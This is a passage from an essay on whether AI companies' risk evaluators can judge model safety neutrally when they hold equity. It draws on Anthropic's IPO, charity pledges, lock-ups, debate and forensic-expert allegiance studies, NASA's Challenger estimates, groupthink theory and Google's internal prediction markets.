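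Evaluators may also hold publicly traded shares in companies that depend on AI. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so an evaluator who sells Anthropic and buys either of them still indirectly owns a small part of Anthropic. Anthropic could also soon join the Nasdaq-100 index, which many ordinary investment funds follow. These stakes are usually minor. In an invented example, if Anthropic made up 3 per cent of a $500,000 retirement fund, its complete collapse would cost the owner $15,000. Such stakes matter more when a verdict would affect the whole industry.

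A cash salary is a stake too, because the company has to survive to pay it. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* describes an interview in which Anthropic asked an applicant how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. An evaluator paid in cash would keep her savings if that happened, but she would probably lose her job.

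It is harder to say how soon she would lose her salary. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* says it has about 5,300 employees. That is nearly $25 million per employee, so a pause of a few months wouldn't threaten anyone's salary. But Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year, and a long halt with little revenue could ruin it. Even then, an evaluator with no shares would lose perhaps a year's income before she found other work, far less than many shareholders would lose.

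### Shares promised to charity

Many Anthropic employees have pledged some of their shares to charity. According to one employee, relatively early staff can pledge up to half of their equity, and Anthropic gives three shares for each one they pledge, while later staff can pledge up to a quarter, and Anthropic gives one for one. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of the staff take part.

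A pledge reduces what the employee personally stands to gain, but the company's match increases the total amount that depends on the share price. An early employee with $10 million in shares who pledges half keeps $5 million. The charities can expect $20 million, $5 million from her and $15 million from the company. If the share price falls by 10 per cent, she loses $500,000 instead of $1 million, and causes she cares about lose $2 million.

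Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and has pledged half of his equity, agrees that money promised to charity is still a source of bias. But he argues that his own shares add very little to it. His colleagues have pledged vastly more than he has, to causes much like the ones he would choose, so he would have about 99 per cent as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed if he owned nothing. (He thinks that his social surroundings distort his judgment far more than his shares do.)

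The arithmetic is plausible. Canelakes relays an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring in roughly $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. An employee whose pledge and match come to $20 million would provide under 1 per cent of the money going to his favourite causes, as long as those causes receive more than $2 billion of the $76 billion total. The argument assumes that he cares about how much the causes receive and not about being the one who gives it, but some donors care a great deal about being the giver. It also leaves out the half of his equity that he hasn't pledged.

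If Thomas is right, paying evaluators in cash won't be enough to make them neutral, because his charitable interest in a high share price doesn't depend on owning shares. An evaluator who owns none but favours the same causes would have nearly the same interest, and so would a supposedly disinterested member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

This interest is more likely to distort beliefs than to cause misreporting. Hardly anyone who wanted to raise money for the poor would knowingly approve a model that might kill people. But someone who badly wants the poor to get that money could find it a little too easy to believe the model is safe.

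Canelakes reports that the co-founders' pledges to give away 80 per cent of their equity came to $112 billion at the listing price. The founders can revoke these pledges, though at least one employee has called his own legally binding. A founder with $20 billion who keeps the promise will have $4 billion left. If the share price then fell by 1 per cent, he would lose $40 million and the charities would lose $160 million. If he treats the pledge as provisional, he would still see the full $200 million as his own loss.

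Pledging shares to charity can also give employees a little power over the company, even as they give up wealth. Anthropic's employees get a special class of stock with votes on certain limited matters. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, this stock is distributed almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged.

### Getting rid of the whole stake

Selling is the simplest way to remove a stake, and it has recently become easier at Anthropic. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after what AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) called the biggest public stock offering ever. OpenAI has not listed. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready to list in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. By 1 December it was aiming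 for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Anthropic's employees can't sell all their shares straight away. After a listing, existing shareholders usually face a lock-up, a period in which they may sell little or nothing. The Tech Portal reports a lock-up of up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5 per cent of the company. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. To sell the rest, they need a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many employees must wait 60 days after making the plan before they sell.

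An evaluator with $2 million in shares could therefore have sold $200,000 worth in November and could sell another $700,000 worth after the results, if the price stayed the same. The remaining $1.1 million has to be sold through preset plans. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* estimates that about 22 per cent of locked shares could be free to sell by early May.

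A risk judge may know weeks before the market does that a release will be late, and a preset plan stops her from selling on that knowledge. But she still owns the shares until the sale date. If her sale is due on 1 June and her report in May, she gains if the report is reassuring and if any bad news comes out after the sale. So she would need a waiting period, judging nothing until she has sold her last share. If Chen and Gesche's result carries over to AI companies, even that may not be enough, because she will still remember what she approved while she owned shares.

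A blind trust would help less than its name suggests. The owner hands her assets to a trustee, who manages them without telling her what he buys or sells. But an evaluator who puts $2 million of Anthropic shares into a trust knows what is in it on the first day. She becomes disinterested only once the trustee has sold the shares and she is confident that he has. Normally he couldn't sell them until the same lock-up ended.

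Hedging means making a second investment that gains when the first one loses. An evaluator with 20,000 Anthropic shares worth $87.64 each, the closing price on 23 November, could buy put options, which give her the right to sell at a fixed price, say $80. Her possible loss would fall from $1.75 million to about $150,000 plus the cost of the options. This would remove most of her financial reason to fear bad news, but she would still hope for good news because she would gain if the price rose. To cancel both incentives, she could sell short, which means borrowing 20,000 shares and selling them now. If she borrowed and sold 30,000, she would profit when the price fell, which would give her a financial reason to condemn the model.

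Lock-up agreements and company trading rules commonly forbid employees to hedge in these ways. An employee of an unlisted company such as OpenAI can't buy options on her shares, so she would have to bet against similar companies, whose prices may not move with her own company's. Canelakes reports that on 23 November the Nasdaq rose by roughly 6 per cent while Anthropic fell by 1.4 per cent. Somebody with $1 million in Anthropic and a $1 million bet against the Nasdaq would have lost money on both, about $74,000 in total that day.

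A listing is therefore useful, mainly because a public price settles what the shares are worth, but the company could buy back its risk judges' shares without one. Their value could be seriously disputed at OpenAI, which cut its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion in September to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes. Removing all equity from ordinary evaluators at Anthropic looks feasible some time in 2027 if the company wants it, but removing the chief executive's does not. Amodei owns about a quarter as many shares as the entire record offering sold, and trying to sell them all would probably alarm the market, so it would be easier to give the final decision to somebody else.

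### Do the biases add up or overlap?

If a company takes away all of its risk judges' equity, how much their estimates improve depends on how equity combines with other sources of bias, such as attachment to the work and the influence of colleagues. The numbers in the following example are invented.

The evidence supports a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, which is −2.20 in log-odds. Equity lowers the judge's log-odds by 0.5, and the other sources of bias together lower them by 1.0. If the effects add up, her log-odds are −3.70 and she estimates the chance at 2.4 per cent. Removing only her equity would raise her estimate to 3.9 per cent, while removing only the other sources would raise it to 6.3 per cent.

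Now suppose that the effects overlap, so that all the sources together can lower her log-odds by at most 1.0, and that the other sources reach that limit without equity. Her estimate is then 3.9 per cent both before and after she sells her shares.

| What is biasing the judge | Belief if the effects add up | Belief if the total can't exceed 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Equity and the other sources | 2.4% | 3.9% |
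| The other sources only | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Equity only | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Nothing | 10% | 10% |

The bias that equity adds may be limited, because people seem to need an excuse for believing what suits them, and the evidence supports only so many excuses. In *Bribing the Self*, an experiment with advisers on commission, biased advice persisted when the advisers had minimal justifications for it and disappeared when they had none. If a judge has already used every plausible excuse out of loyalty to her project, owning shares would not bias her further. The flat-fee agents in the accounting study are consistent with this explanation, although there were too few of them to prove it.

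If the effects overlap, a company that switches to cash pay without addressing the other sources of bias will see no change in its estimate. That would not show that equity is harmless. Once the company had dealt with the other sources, equity alone would still keep the estimate at 6.3 per cent, and switching to cash pay would then raise it to 10.

Even if the effects add up, a better estimate doesn't always change the decision. If the company refuses to release any model with more than a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous, moving this judge from equity to cash changes her decision from approval to refusal. If the limit is 5 per cent, she approves the model either way, and only removing the other sources of bias would make her refuse.

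Comparing newcomers with veterans may not show whether the effects of equity and the other sources overlap. Suppose the other sources add up to only 0.3 for a new evaluator. Equity brings her total to 0.8, which is below the limit of 1.0, so it lowers her estimate from 7.6 to 4.8 per cent with or without the limit. If cash pay raised newcomers' estimates but left veterans' unchanged, the effects would therefore appear to overlap. But Chen and Gesche's experiment suggests that the veterans may instead be defending what they approved when they had shares.

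A company could separate the two explanations by randomly giving new evaluators either equity or the same value in cash, then following both groups for several years. The cash group would never have held shares, so they would have no past judgments biased by equity to defend. If the effects of equity and attachment to the work add up, the gap in log-odds between the groups should stay about the same as everyone grows more attached. If the effects overlap, the gap should shrink as the cash group gradually becomes as optimistic as the shareholders.

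## Attachment to a project, a role and a career

An evaluator who has never owned shares in her company could still have reasons to want its models to be safe. She may have spent four years building the safeguards she now judges, and she would like that work to have been worthwhile. She also has a reputation to protect and probably hopes for a better job.

William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, treats attachment to the work as a separate problem from money. He worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning. He thinks a company facing a decision that risks disaster should at least involve people without a conflict of interest, rather than leave it to people with vast amounts of money or power at stake. He adds that people who have worked long and hard on a system, including on its safety, also can't be relied on to think critically about what might go wrong with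 it. This group would include many of the people Scholl wants to pay in cash.

Saunders offers no data for this, and his own career does not fit it well. While he was at OpenAI, he and several others argued that the company should commit to not releasing systems in the two highest risk categories unless it could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment. These people could evidently imagine the downsides of what they were helping to build, although many or all of them had left by the time he wrote.

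The Mayraz formula can account for attachment because it measures payoffs in utility, not dollars. Suppose an evaluator would give up $300,000 to avoid learning that her four years of work had failed. In the formula, that has the same effect as the $300,000 of shares in the earlier example. It lowers her estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to about 5, and selling shares would not remove this effect.

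Attachment can make people optimistic or pessimistic, depending partly on their role. A colleague whose job is to break the safeguards, and who built her reputation by finding flaws that others missed, may hope to find one in the next model too. Roles are easier to study than long projects because experimenters can assign them at random.

### Debaters who didn't choose their side

The allegiance effect is people's tendency to judge in favour of their own side, method or project without being paid for the result. Competitive debating is a good place to look for it, because debaters know that their sides are assigned at random and so have no reason to think they were given the better case.

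*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The debaters learned the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. Just before the first speech, they estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, did their country more harm than good. The debaters also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would do well in the debates in other rooms, which their own skill could not affect.

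At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the two groups had the same average beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation they were 7.2 percentage points apart, each leaning towards the answer that helped its own case. They were also 5.9 points apart on the strength of the two sides. Both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. Before the debate, there was no clear effect on how the debaters divided money between charities.

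Money can't explain these gaps. Debaters are unpaid, and the survey's prizes rewarded accuracy, which gave both sides a reason to answer honestly. At the two online tournaments, the researchers randomly offered either €5 or €50 for an accurate answer. The factual gap was about the same for both prizes. The confidence gap was about 4 points smaller with the larger prize, but that difference could be due to chance. Reputation could still be a cause, because a debater who wins gains status among people she respects, and Schwardmann and colleagues couldn't separate that reward from the pleasure of persuading.

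The effect is modest. A gap of 7 points near the middle of the scale puts each side roughly 0.15 from neutral in log-odds. The same shift would lower a risk judge's estimate from 10 per cent to a little under 9. But the debaters had held their positions for only a quarter of an hour, and in the online tournaments most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day.

Nobody knows how much several years in a role would increase this bias, and experience may even reduce it. Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a factual gap of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest. But they were no less biased about which side had the stronger case, which is closer to the kind of judgment a risk judge has to make.

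An hour of hearing the other side made little difference. The factual gap narrowed to about 5 points and the confidence gap widened to about 8, but neither change was statistically clear. Political disagreement did shrink. Left-leaning and right-leaning debaters were 4.6 points apart on the facts before the debates and 1.4 points apart afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the debate kept reinforcing people's assigned sides but not their politics, since many were arguing against their own political views. Working at an AI company may reinforce an employee's side in the same way, because she takes it up again every working day.

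The adjudicators, the experts who score the debates, came close to being disinterested judges. At the online tournaments they answered the same factual questions as the debaters, and their average belief fell between those of the two sides. Their answers gave them a 69 per cent chance of winning the accuracy prize, against about 65 per cent for the debaters. Some of this small advantage may come from greater experience rather than from having no side.

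The adjudicators also predicted the bias fairly well. They expected a factual gap of 10.5 points at the online tournaments, and the actual gap was 7.8. Debaters talked themselves into things even though people who knew debating well could see that this happens.

These results also weaken one prediction of the Mayraz formula. A debater wins by persuading the adjudicators, so her stake is more in the verdict than in the facts. On Mayraz's account, she should argue her side hard but keep an unbiased private view. Yet the debaters' private views also shifted toward the side they argued. A risk judge whose job is to get a model through its review might likewise come to believe it is safe, even if she owns nothing whose value depends on its safety.

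### Experts who thought they had a client

Forensic psychologists who advise American courts on dangerous offenders are more like people who judge AI risk than debaters are. Some states can keep a sex offender confined after his sentence ends if experts judge him likely to offend again, and both sides may hire experts. These experts tend to reach conclusions that suit whoever hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that this could simply mean lawyers pick experts who already agree with them.

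In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and his colleagues removed that possibility by assigning the sides themselves. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. Some believed they were working for the defence and others for the prosecution.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how the experts received two days of free training and returned a few weeks later to score real case files. Before scoring them, they met a lawyer from the side they had been misled into thinking they worked for. The lawyer made slightly slanted but realistic remarks, such as that not every sex offender poses a high risk. The meeting took 15 minutes, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

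Experts working for the prosecution gave the same men higher risk scores than experts working for the defence did. On the PCL-R, a 40-point checklist of psychopathic traits, the average difference was about three points in each of the three main cases. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations, more than three times the debaters' gaps. The bias was weaker on the Static-99R, a tool that leaves less room for judgment. This agrees with the earlier evidence on ambiguity, and it suggests that AI risk reports may be prone to the same bias, because they mostly require the sort of judgment that the PCL-R does.

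The experts accepted that allegiance existed in their profession but often had what Murrie and Boccaccini call a "blind spot" about themselves. Pacific Standard reports that the blind spot persisted even after the researchers sent participants their scores so they could see how they compared.

Every expert received $400, regardless of side or scores. That fee is much like a salary, and it didn't prevent the bias. But the experts still had a financial incentive, because the lawyers also hinted at more paid work later. They might have leaned towards the client out of loyalty, because of the slanted briefing, or in the hope of another $400. They may also have shaded their scores without believing them, because they thought that was what the client was paying for. The debaters are better evidence about sincere belief because they were offered prizes for accuracy.

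A newer experiment comes closer to removing the hope of future work. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess whether an allegation of child abuse was credible. The participants imagined that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. They received a €5 or €7 voucher, or course credit, regardless of their side.

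Here the effect was much less clear. Among participants using the ordinary method, those hired by the victim's lawyer put the chance that the allegation was credible at 28 per cent on average, against 22 per cent for those hired by the defence. The other half used a grid to compare rival explanations, and their averages were 27 and 19 per cent. These differences are in the expected direction but could fairly easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.060 across all three kinds of client). The client did affect which evidence participants called most important, though this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Filling in the grid did not noticeably reduce that effect.

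The comparison with the German study doesn't establish that the prospect of more work produced most of the bias in the American study, because the two differed in other ways. More than half of the Germans were enrolled as students, and they spent about half an hour on an exercise they knew was imaginary, whereas the Americans thought they were advising on real offenders. The German study also recruited fewer people than planned. German experts must rule out other explanations before they call a statement credible, which may have kept everyone's ratings low. Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier sets of experiments that used the same letters from imaginary clients, only one of which produced an allegiance effect. Working for one side can probably bias an expert even without pay, but not reliably in a short exercise.

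### NASA's estimates before and after Challenger

Participants in these studies held their roles for a few days at most. The engineers and managers of the American space shuttle had worked on it for years when Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA is a government agency, so its staff had no shares in it.

Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, and his *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* became an appendix to its report. He collected people's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

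Unlike estimates of catastrophic AI risk, these estimates can be checked against a long record. The shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and two of them, or about 1 in 68, ended in disaster. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. Before Challenger, however, people could learn very little from the record, because all 24 earlier flights had come home, and there was a 79 per cent chance of that even at the engineers' rate.

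Feynman also gathered estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Pressure from the organisation explains the managers' optimism better than attachment to their own work does. Marshall's engineers worked on the hardware and had plenty of reason to be attached to the shuttle, yet their estimate of the risk was more than 300 times as high as that of the managers they reported to. Managers had to keep the flights going and defend the programme to Congress, and the main report of the Rogers Commission inquiry has a chapter titled "Pressures on the System". The managers may also have known less,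 because a manager may see only a summary of a problem, such as a cracked turbine blade, that an engineer sees directly.

The Rocketdyne figure is easier to explain by attachment. Its engineers knew the engine at least as well as Marshall's did, but they were judging their own company's product, and they thought it about 33 times less likely to fail than Marshall's engineers did. However, Rocketdyne belonged to a private company with a commercial interest in selling engines, so we can't separate the effect of pride from that of money.

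The managers' figure may not have been a sincere estimate. It differs from the engineers' by 6.9 in log-odds, over nine times the shift in the invented shareholder example. NASA argued in one document that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Somebody seems to have turned a requirement into a prediction. Feynman accused management of exaggerating "to the point of fantasy" but left open whether the exaggeration was for internal or external use. In June 1986 he said that NASA had either intentionally misled people or lacked common sense, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*.

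Parts of the record do look like sincere self-deception. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets. The seals were not designed to withstand this. In one case the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge and calling the bridge three times as strong as it needs to be. The officials made this argument openly to one another when deciding whether to fly, so they probably believed it.

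The standards also slipped over time. The original rule for certifying engine parts required two samples to run without failure for twice as long as the part would have to last. The aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades cracked, NASA stopped requiring the doubled running time and then began to count only a broken blade as a failure. It treated each successful flight as a reason to accept the same risk again. Someone who had approved the last flight would have found it hard to reject the next one on the same evidence, much as the advisers kept recommending the lottery after their bonus had ended.

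Feynman interviewed the engineers after the accident, when they had good reason to take failure seriously, so hindsight may have raised their estimates. But hindsight can explain at most a small part of the gap, because the flight record alone rules out the managers' figure. Pressure seems the better explanation for why managers and engineers differed so much, though attachment may have helped managers believe what the pressure encouraged them to say, and neither pressure nor attachment depended on equity.

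The engineers' estimates are evidence against the strong version of Saunders's claim. They had worked on the shuttle for years and still gave estimates close to its eventual record. Looking for faults was part of their job, while managers had to keep the programme flying. If the same is true at AI companies, a person's duties may affect her judgment of a model more than the time she has spent on it.

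### Career rewards

An organisation pressures its staff largely through their careers. If an evaluator knows which verdicts lead to promotion, her manager doesn't have to order her to approve a model.

The problem is worse because people see the harm from blocking a model but not the benefit. If an evaluator blocks a safe model, the company loses revenue, her colleagues lose months of work, and everyone knows she made the decision. But if she blocks a dangerous one, nobody sees the disaster she prevented. Suppose she loses one unit of professional standing for blocking any model and 50 for approving one that causes a catastrophe. Approving is then better for her career whenever she puts the chance of catastrophe below 2 per cent. That threshold is far too high for something that could kill thousands of people, even though her workplace punishes the worse mistake 50 times as heavily.

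An evaluator who hopes to move to a regulator or a campaign group may gain from a reputation for being strict, which would bias her towards pessimism. Paying her in cash instead of equity would remove a financial reason for optimism but leave her career reason for pessimism in place.

It is hard to measure how much career rewards bias anyone. The American forensic study paid all the experts the same, but they all heard the hint about future work along with the lawyer's briefing, so the effects of the two can't be separated. A better version would give the hint to only half of them. The accounting experiment with hired agents did something similar by letting only one group hope for future business, but it was too small to settle the question.

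Employment records would offer far more cases, but they are difficult to interpret. A government evaluator on a fixed salary might give a company's models generous assessments and later take a job there. She may have been generous because she wanted the job. Or the company may have hired her because it liked views she had held all along, or because she understood its systems unusually well, which may also be why she was less worried about them. Researchers would need to compare her assessments of companies that might hire her with her assessments of companies that couldn't, preferably both when the companies were recruiting and when they weren't. Even then, they would be measuring the appeal of the whole job, including any equity.

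People can also be kept quiet by the risk of losing both their job and their equity. Saunders writes that OpenAI gave departing employees agreements under which they could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about the company. He points out that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group and then used such an agreement to keep that person from warning the public or the government. The company took steps to undo these arrangements after they became public. An employer can't threaten to cancel salary it has already paid, so being paid in cash would have protected the dissenter. That protection is separate from any effect of removing a stake in the share price, and it mainly helps people report what they already believe.

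### Is a career just money paid later?

A promotion brings a higher salary, and a good reputation brings better job offers, so one could object that career rewards are also a financial stake. If so, a risk judge paid in cash instead of equity would still gain financially from reporting good news, and she wouldn't be disinterested.

The remaining payment could easily be the larger one. Take an evaluator with $2 million in shares who is considering a verdict that would delay a release and lower the share price by 1 per cent. It would cost her $20,000. Now suppose that a promotion would bring her an extra $100,000 a year for five years, and that the unwelcome verdict cuts her chance of getting it by 10 percentage points. That costs her $50,000 on average. Selling all her shares would reduce the total cost of giving the verdict from $70,000 to $50,000, so most of her financial reason to approve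 the release would remain. (The numbers are invented, but none of them is extravagant for a frontier AI company.)

The shares matter more than the career when a verdict would end the company's main business. The same evaluator could lose most of her $2 million, while the damage to her career would cost her perhaps a year's income and an awkward search for work. Equity also matters more at the top. Amodei is already chief executive, so no promotion could be worth as much to him as the $140 million or more he loses when the share price falls by 1 per cent. So if careers are a form of money, replacing equity with cash should reduce bias least for the ordinary evaluator deciding whether to ask for another three weeks of testing, which is probably the decision she faces most often.

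But the objection covers only part of the problem. An evaluator close to retirement, with no shares and no prospect of promotion, may still want her life's work to have done some good. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted within 15 minutes toward a side they hadn't chosen, even though they were offered money only for getting the facts right. A company could fix an evaluator's salary, buy back her shares and guarantee her job for ten years without making her neutral.

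## Colleagues' beliefs and who gets hired

Even an evaluator with no shares and no particular pride in her own work could be influenced by her colleagues' confidence, since many of them own equity or helped build the models she judges. Or she might have been optimistic before she joined, and taken the job partly for that reason. That would be prior selection, a bias that arises in a group because people with certain beliefs were more likely to join, be hired or stay. Either way, the company ends up with staff who sincerely agree that its models are safe, and paying the evaluator in cash may not change what any of them thinks.

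### How denial spreads

The economist Roland Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, offers a theory of how a whole organisation can ignore bad news that every member has seen. The members work on a joint project, and each receives a payoff of

U_i = θ × [α e_i + (1 − α) e_−i]

Here e_i is 1 if person i carries on with the project and 0 if she stops, and e_−i is the average of everyone else's choices. The number α is the share of her result that depends on her own choice, and 1 − α is the share that depends on her colleagues' choices. The value of the project is θ (theta), which is θ_H after good news and a lower number, θ_L, after bad news.

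People in the theory also enjoy looking forward to a good result and dread a bad one, and a number s measures how strongly they feel this. Someone who sees bad news can accept it and stop work, or talk herself out of believing it and carry on. Ignoring the news feels better for a while but harms her later.

Whether colleagues' denial spreads to her depends on the sign of θ_L. If a new model turns out to be mediocre but harmless, colleagues who stay enthusiastic and keep improving it do her some good. That makes the bad news easier to face, so she has less reason to ignore it. But if the model is dangerous, θ_L is negative, and colleagues who carry on make things worse for her. The truth is then more frightening than if they had stopped, so she has more reason to ignore it. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

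In an example with invented numbers, a project is worth 10 to each member if it is sound and −10 if it is flawed. A fifth of that payoff depends on the member's own choice (α = 0.2), and the effort of carrying on reduces her payoff by 1. Each unit she expects to gain or lose later gives her a quarter of a unit of hope or dread now (s = 0.25). The project starts with a 90 per cent chance of being sound, but then a warning arrives that it is flawed. If she ignores the warning, she goes back to being 90 per cent confident that it is sound and carries on.

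Suppose her colleagues accept the warning and stop. If she accepts it too, she gains and loses nothing. If she ignores it, she gains 2.2 in hope from looking forward to an average payoff of 8.8, but she loses 1 through effort and later another 2 through her own mistake. Ignoring the warning would leave her 0.8 worse off, so she accepts it.

Suppose her colleagues ignore the warning. If she accepts it, she knows she will lose 8 because of them, and dread takes away another 2, so she ends up 10 worse off. If she ignores it, she expects to gain 8, and that hope is worth 2 to her, but she then spends 1 and loses 10. She ends up 9 worse off, which is slightly better than if she had accepted the warning.

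| | Colleagues accept the warning | Colleagues ignore the warning |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | 0 | −10 |
| She ignores it | −0.8 | −9 |

The same people with the same evidence could therefore settle into either habit, and each habit would sustain itself. All of them would be better off facing the facts together, but none of them gains by being the first to do it. Bénabou shows that both habits can last, for some values of s, if

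(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

where q is the initial chance of good news. The left side is the ordinary temptation to believe that the project is sound, and the right side is the harm that colleagues' delusions do. In the example they are 2 and 8, and both habits can last for any s between about 0.19 and 0.30.

Bénabou expects the worst delusions in ventures that involve a new and complex technology and are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, especially if the people involved can't easily get out. Frontier AI companies fit that description well. But a theory can only show that denial could spread this way, not how often it does.

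### If only the judges give up their shares

Shares tie an evaluator's wealth to what her colleagues do, so removing her shares should make her less susceptible to their denial. Suppose cash pay halves what she stands to gain or lose from their decisions and leaves the consequences of her own work unchanged. If they all ignore the warning, she now loses 5 by accepting it and 5.8 by ignoring it, so she would rather accept it.

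This counts in favour of Scholl's proposal, and the earlier experiments couldn't have shown it because their participants had no colleagues with shares. But if cash pay reduced her exposure to her colleagues' decisions by only a quarter, she would lose 7.5 by accepting the warning and 7.4 by ignoring it, so she would still ignore it. Switching the evaluator with $2 million in vested shares to cash pay reduced her stake by just 13 per cent.

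Even without shares, someone who judges AI risk at a company would still have some stake in what her colleagues do, because her job and perhaps her life depend on it. If she couldn't bear to work for a company that was about to do something terrible, she would have a motive to believe that hers wasn't, however it paid her.

Her colleagues still own their shares, so their incentives haven't changed. Bénabou considers what happens when a person with different payoffs tries to remind everyone of the bad news. If the others have already done the work, listening to her would only spoil their hopes, so they refuse, and they may even turn on her. He calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. He adds that the others may suspect the motives of someone with different payoffs, such as a judge paid in cash.

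An evaluator who can stop a release is harder to ignore than one who can only warn about it. In the theory, people gain less by ignoring bad news if they expect to have to face it later. Colleagues who know that the model needs approval from an evaluator with no shares might therefore face its flaws sooner, even though they own equity themselves. They would not have this reason to do so if management could overrule the evaluator.

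The theory also suggests that it matters whose equity is removed. In a version with unequal roles, a worker can lose her job because her manager is overoptimistic, but an overoptimistic worker does the manager little harm. Beliefs then pass mostly from managers to workers, who tend to face or avoid the facts as their manager does. If that is right, a company that pays cash instead of equity to the experts who draft its risk reports, but lets its chief executive keep his shares, leaves the more influential source of optimism in place.

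Bénabou deliberately leaves out a more ordinary kind of influence, which is learning from colleagues' opinions. Everyone in his theory has seen the same news, so nobody has anything to learn from anyone else. Real colleagues do have information to share, and it is sensible to listen to them. Suppose an evaluator's own reading of the evidence gives a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, her colleagues put it at 2 per cent, and she gives their view as much weight as her own. Averaging the log-odds brings her to 4.5 per cent. That is an improvement if her colleagues know something she doesn't, but if they arrived at 2 per cent because of their shares, their equity has biased her estimate even though she owns none.

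### Bets inside Google

From April 2005, Google's employees could bet in prediction markets on questions such as how many people would use Gmail by the end of the quarter, or whether a project would finish on time. Their bets left an unusually detailed record of what they believed about their own company. A contract on an outcome paid one Gooble, a unit of play money, if the outcome happened, so a price of 0.46 meant roughly that the traders gave it a 46 per cent chance. At the end of each quarter, Google turned the Goobles into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or about $25 to $100 per active trader.

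Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, analysed the bets that 1,463 Google employees made in the company's prediction markets over two and a half years. Bo Cowgill worked at Google and helped to start the markets. On average, the traders overpriced outcomes that were good for Google by 10 percentage points. The error was largest in markets with two outcomes, where the outcome better for Google traded at an average of 46 per cent but paid off about 20 per cent of the time. In markets with five outcomes, the optimism was slight.

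Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because Google's share price more than tripled over the same period. The optimism was also limited to matters employees partly controlled, such as deadlines and office openings. They were not too optimistic about demand for Google's products or outside events that would affect the company.

That pattern could reflect misreporting. The prices appeared on the home page of Google's internal website, and a team might bet on its own deadline to impress management. But the optimism rose on days when Google's shares rose, and faded within a day or two. A team's wish to look good shouldn't depend on that day's share price, so part of the optimism was probably sincere.

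In a later study, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, looked at who was making the optimistic bets. People working on the project in question were more likely to take the optimistic side, and so were their friends. This fits both attachment to one's own work and the influence of colleagues, and it could also be strategic. Together these insiders made only about a tenth of the trades. Software engineers who had been at headquarters for longer were less optimistic than other traders and made more profitable bets. (The two studies disagree about programmers as a whole. The first found them optimistic, while the second found that they tended to bet against the bias.)

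New employees were also more optimistic than others, whereas the veterans should have been the most optimistic if bias came from years of daily contact with enthusiastic colleagues. Selection and inexperience are better explanations. People who choose to work at Google may already think highly of it. Most of the new employees had also come straight from university, and they may not have realised that Google sets its targets so that teams hit them only about 65 per cent of the time.

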